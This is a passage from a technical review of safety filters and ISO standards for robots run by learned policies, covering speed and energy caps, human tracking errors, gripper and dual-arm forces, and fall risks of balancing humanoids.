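A filter that pushes the arm off its usual path can make a learned policy fail at its task, because the camera images may no longer resemble the training data and the policy may not recover. Römer and colleagues therefore adapted the SARA approach to slow the robot along the path the policy had chosen. Their filter, PACS, checks the motion 1,000 times a second.

The PACS filter was tested on a Franka FR3 arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Without the filter, the policies broke the safety rules 56% of the time on average, and no run was free of violations. With it, they broke none and completed 80% of their tasks, compared with 79% without it. In the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS but only 43% with a control barrier function that pushed it away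 from the person.

These violations were identified from calculated distances and energies, not force measurements. PACS limited the robot to 0.014 J near a trapped hand and 0.265 J near a free one, which correspond to speeds of about 0.10 and 0.42 m/s for an effective mass of 3 kg. Testing collisions at those speeds on a measuring device would be a natural next step.

Braking works well when a person will soon move away, but it can't get the robot past a box that stays in its path. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) let the filter steer around obstacles. To prepare the policy for these detours, they replaced some of the usual demonstrations with ones that reached the same goal by curved or sideways paths. On a real Franka Panda, this raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 0% to as much as 90%.

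The filter also needs a model of what it protects. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that models only the gripper, as an ellipsoid measured in advance. It does not cover the elbow, and a screwdriver held in the gripper could stick out of the ellipsoid. The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and treats any object in the gripper as part of the arm. In simulation, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% for the policy π0.5. The robot still collided in about one run in eleven, so even a filter based on a mathematical guarantee needs tests that count actual contacts.

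### When the filter misjudges where people are

The guarantee for SARA shield depends on measuring people's positions within a fixed error and delay. If the tracking data are 0.1 seconds old, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s could be 16 cm from its recorded position. The filter can allow for that displacement, but not for a person the cameras have missed.

Thumm and colleagues used motion capture, which is more accurate than most workplace cameras. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the body with a camera and used a radar sensor as a cross-check. The points end at the wrist, so an outstretched hand could take up most of the 0.25 m minimum distance.

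SARA shield also assumes that people do not move into the robot in a way that hurts them. The spring model predicts a force of about 330 N, above the impact limit, when someone swings a hand at 1.6 m/s into a stationary 12 kg arm. No filter on the robot's commands can prevent that, although padding would help.

These weaknesses limit how fast a robot with a filter can safely move. An uncertified filter can make contacts rarer and gentler, but the fixed cap still has to be low enough to keep contact within limits if the filter fails. Raising the cap would require tracking and calculation as reliable as the robot's other safety functions. Parma and colleagues report that certified systems for tracking people have started to reach the market, but Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial sites still set their limits for the worst case.

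### Heavy loads, closing grippers and second arms

A speed cap does not limit force if the robot picks up something heavier than expected. An extra 4 kg would raise the robot's effective mass from 12 to 16 kg and the force on a trapped hand by about 15%, from 280 to 323 N at the same speed. An energy filter set for too low a payload would also allow too much force, because it would underestimate the robot's energy. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) includes a clause on payload setting, but a learned policy may choose an object whose weight nobody has entered. The simplest solution is to test with the heaviest object the gripper can lift.

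A limit on the arm's speed or kinetic energy does not control how hard the gripper's jaws close, and they can crush a finger while the arm is standing still. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) points out that ISO 10218-1 does not count the gripper as part of the robot. Since a policy can command the jaws to close at any moment, the tester should measure their force and pressure at the highest available setting. If either is too high, the gripper's hardware or its own safety function has to limit it, because the policy could change a lower setting in the task software.

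Two arms can together exceed a limit that each one meets alone. Suppose each has an effective mass of 12 kg and moves at 0.30 m/s. One arm would then squeeze a hand against a table with 280 N. If the two arms catch the hand between them, the spring model gives about 396 N, or 41% more. Each arm would have to slow to about 0.21 m/s to bring the force back to 280 N. A separate cap for each arm works only if the tester sets it with the other arm in mind. SARA shield checks for trapping between two links of the same robot, and a two-armed robot would need a similar check across both arms.

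### Robots too weak to need a speed cap

A weak robot can protect people without relying on software. Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, a Class I robot has at most 10 kg of moving mass, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N. All other industrial robots are Class II. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the Class I limits apply to what the robot can physically do without help from safety functions. A UR10e with its speed set to 250 mm/s is therefore still Class II.

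A Class I robot suits a learned policy because no command can make it strong or fast, but it may still cause pain if the contact area is small. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that 50 N over 0.5 cm² gives 100 N/cm², which they say is below the pain limits for every body area studied. This is true of the limits based on the Mainz data, but the Magdeburg control group reported pain at much lower pressures on the abdomen, palm and thigh. With the screwdriver from the earlier example, 50 N would produce more than 800 N/cm².

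The force test may also miss the initial impact. Ferraro and colleagues interpret the 50 N as the force of a sustained squeeze. In the spring model, an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg moving at 250 mm/s could still hit a trapped hand with about 150 N. That is below the impact limit for a hand, but three times the force in the robot's classification.

The class also determines how reliable the safety functions must be. The standard rates them by performance level, from a to e, according to how rarely they fail dangerously. Class I robots need level b, and Class II robots need the stricter level d. One way to meet the Class II requirement is to keep the probability of a dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. Nobody could demonstrate that for a learned policy by running trials, which is a strong reason to keep the policy out of the safety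 functions.

Ferraro and colleagues show that adding a more reliable gripper stop to a Class I robot leaves the system at level b if the complete stop depends on both parts, because the weaker part limits the reliability of the whole system.

The standard also covers how engineers set and check the parameters of safety functions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it includes checksums, which show whether a parameter has changed. This approach suits a fixed speed limit much better than a safety function that keeps learning, because learning would change the parameters without anyone approving the new values.

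### Robots that can fall on someone

Every method described so far stops the robot as a last resort, but stopping can be dangerous for a robot that has to balance. Unlike an arm bolted to a bench, which stays where it is when its brakes close, a two-legged robot that loses power may collapse onto someone nearby.

Capping the speed of a robot's arms would not reduce the force of its body hitting someone as it falls. If a robot 1.3 m tall and weighing 35 kg toppled like a rigid pole, its top would be moving at about 3.4 m/s when it had dropped to a height of 0.9 m, roughly hip height, with an effective mass of nearly 12 kg. In the spring model, it would hit a free hand with about 710 N, two and a half times the impact limit. A real robot may bend its knees or catch itself.

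A speed limit measured relative to the robot's body would also leave out the speed of the body itself as it moves on wheels or legs. If a platform drives at 0.5 m/s while its arm reaches forward at 0.25 m/s, the hand approaches a person at 0.75 m/s. The tester would need to cap the combined speed or measure collisions while both the platform and the arm are moving. Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to be Class II, because the mass of a moving base counts towards the 10 kg.

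Filters for whole-body motion also have to account for how closely the robot follows its planned path. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a test in which a humanoid made a karate chop near an obstacle. A filter had made the planned motion safe, but the robot overshot when the policy carried it out. A further filter that accounted for the robot's dynamics kept the robot safe even when the plan was unsafe, but made its movement slightly more cautious.

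The new standard ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms that need active control to stay upright. No published ISO standard covered these robots when ISO received the proposal for this one. ISO 10218 covers industrial arms but not the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that actively balance, and the standard for service robots does not apply to factories.

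ISO had a working draft of the standard in June 2025, and DIN lists a project to adopt it in Europe, which began in January 2026. By June 2026, ISO had moved the standard to the committee draft stage, when experts can still change the requirements. Until it is published, companies that use balancing robots have to work out for themselves how to test a fall.
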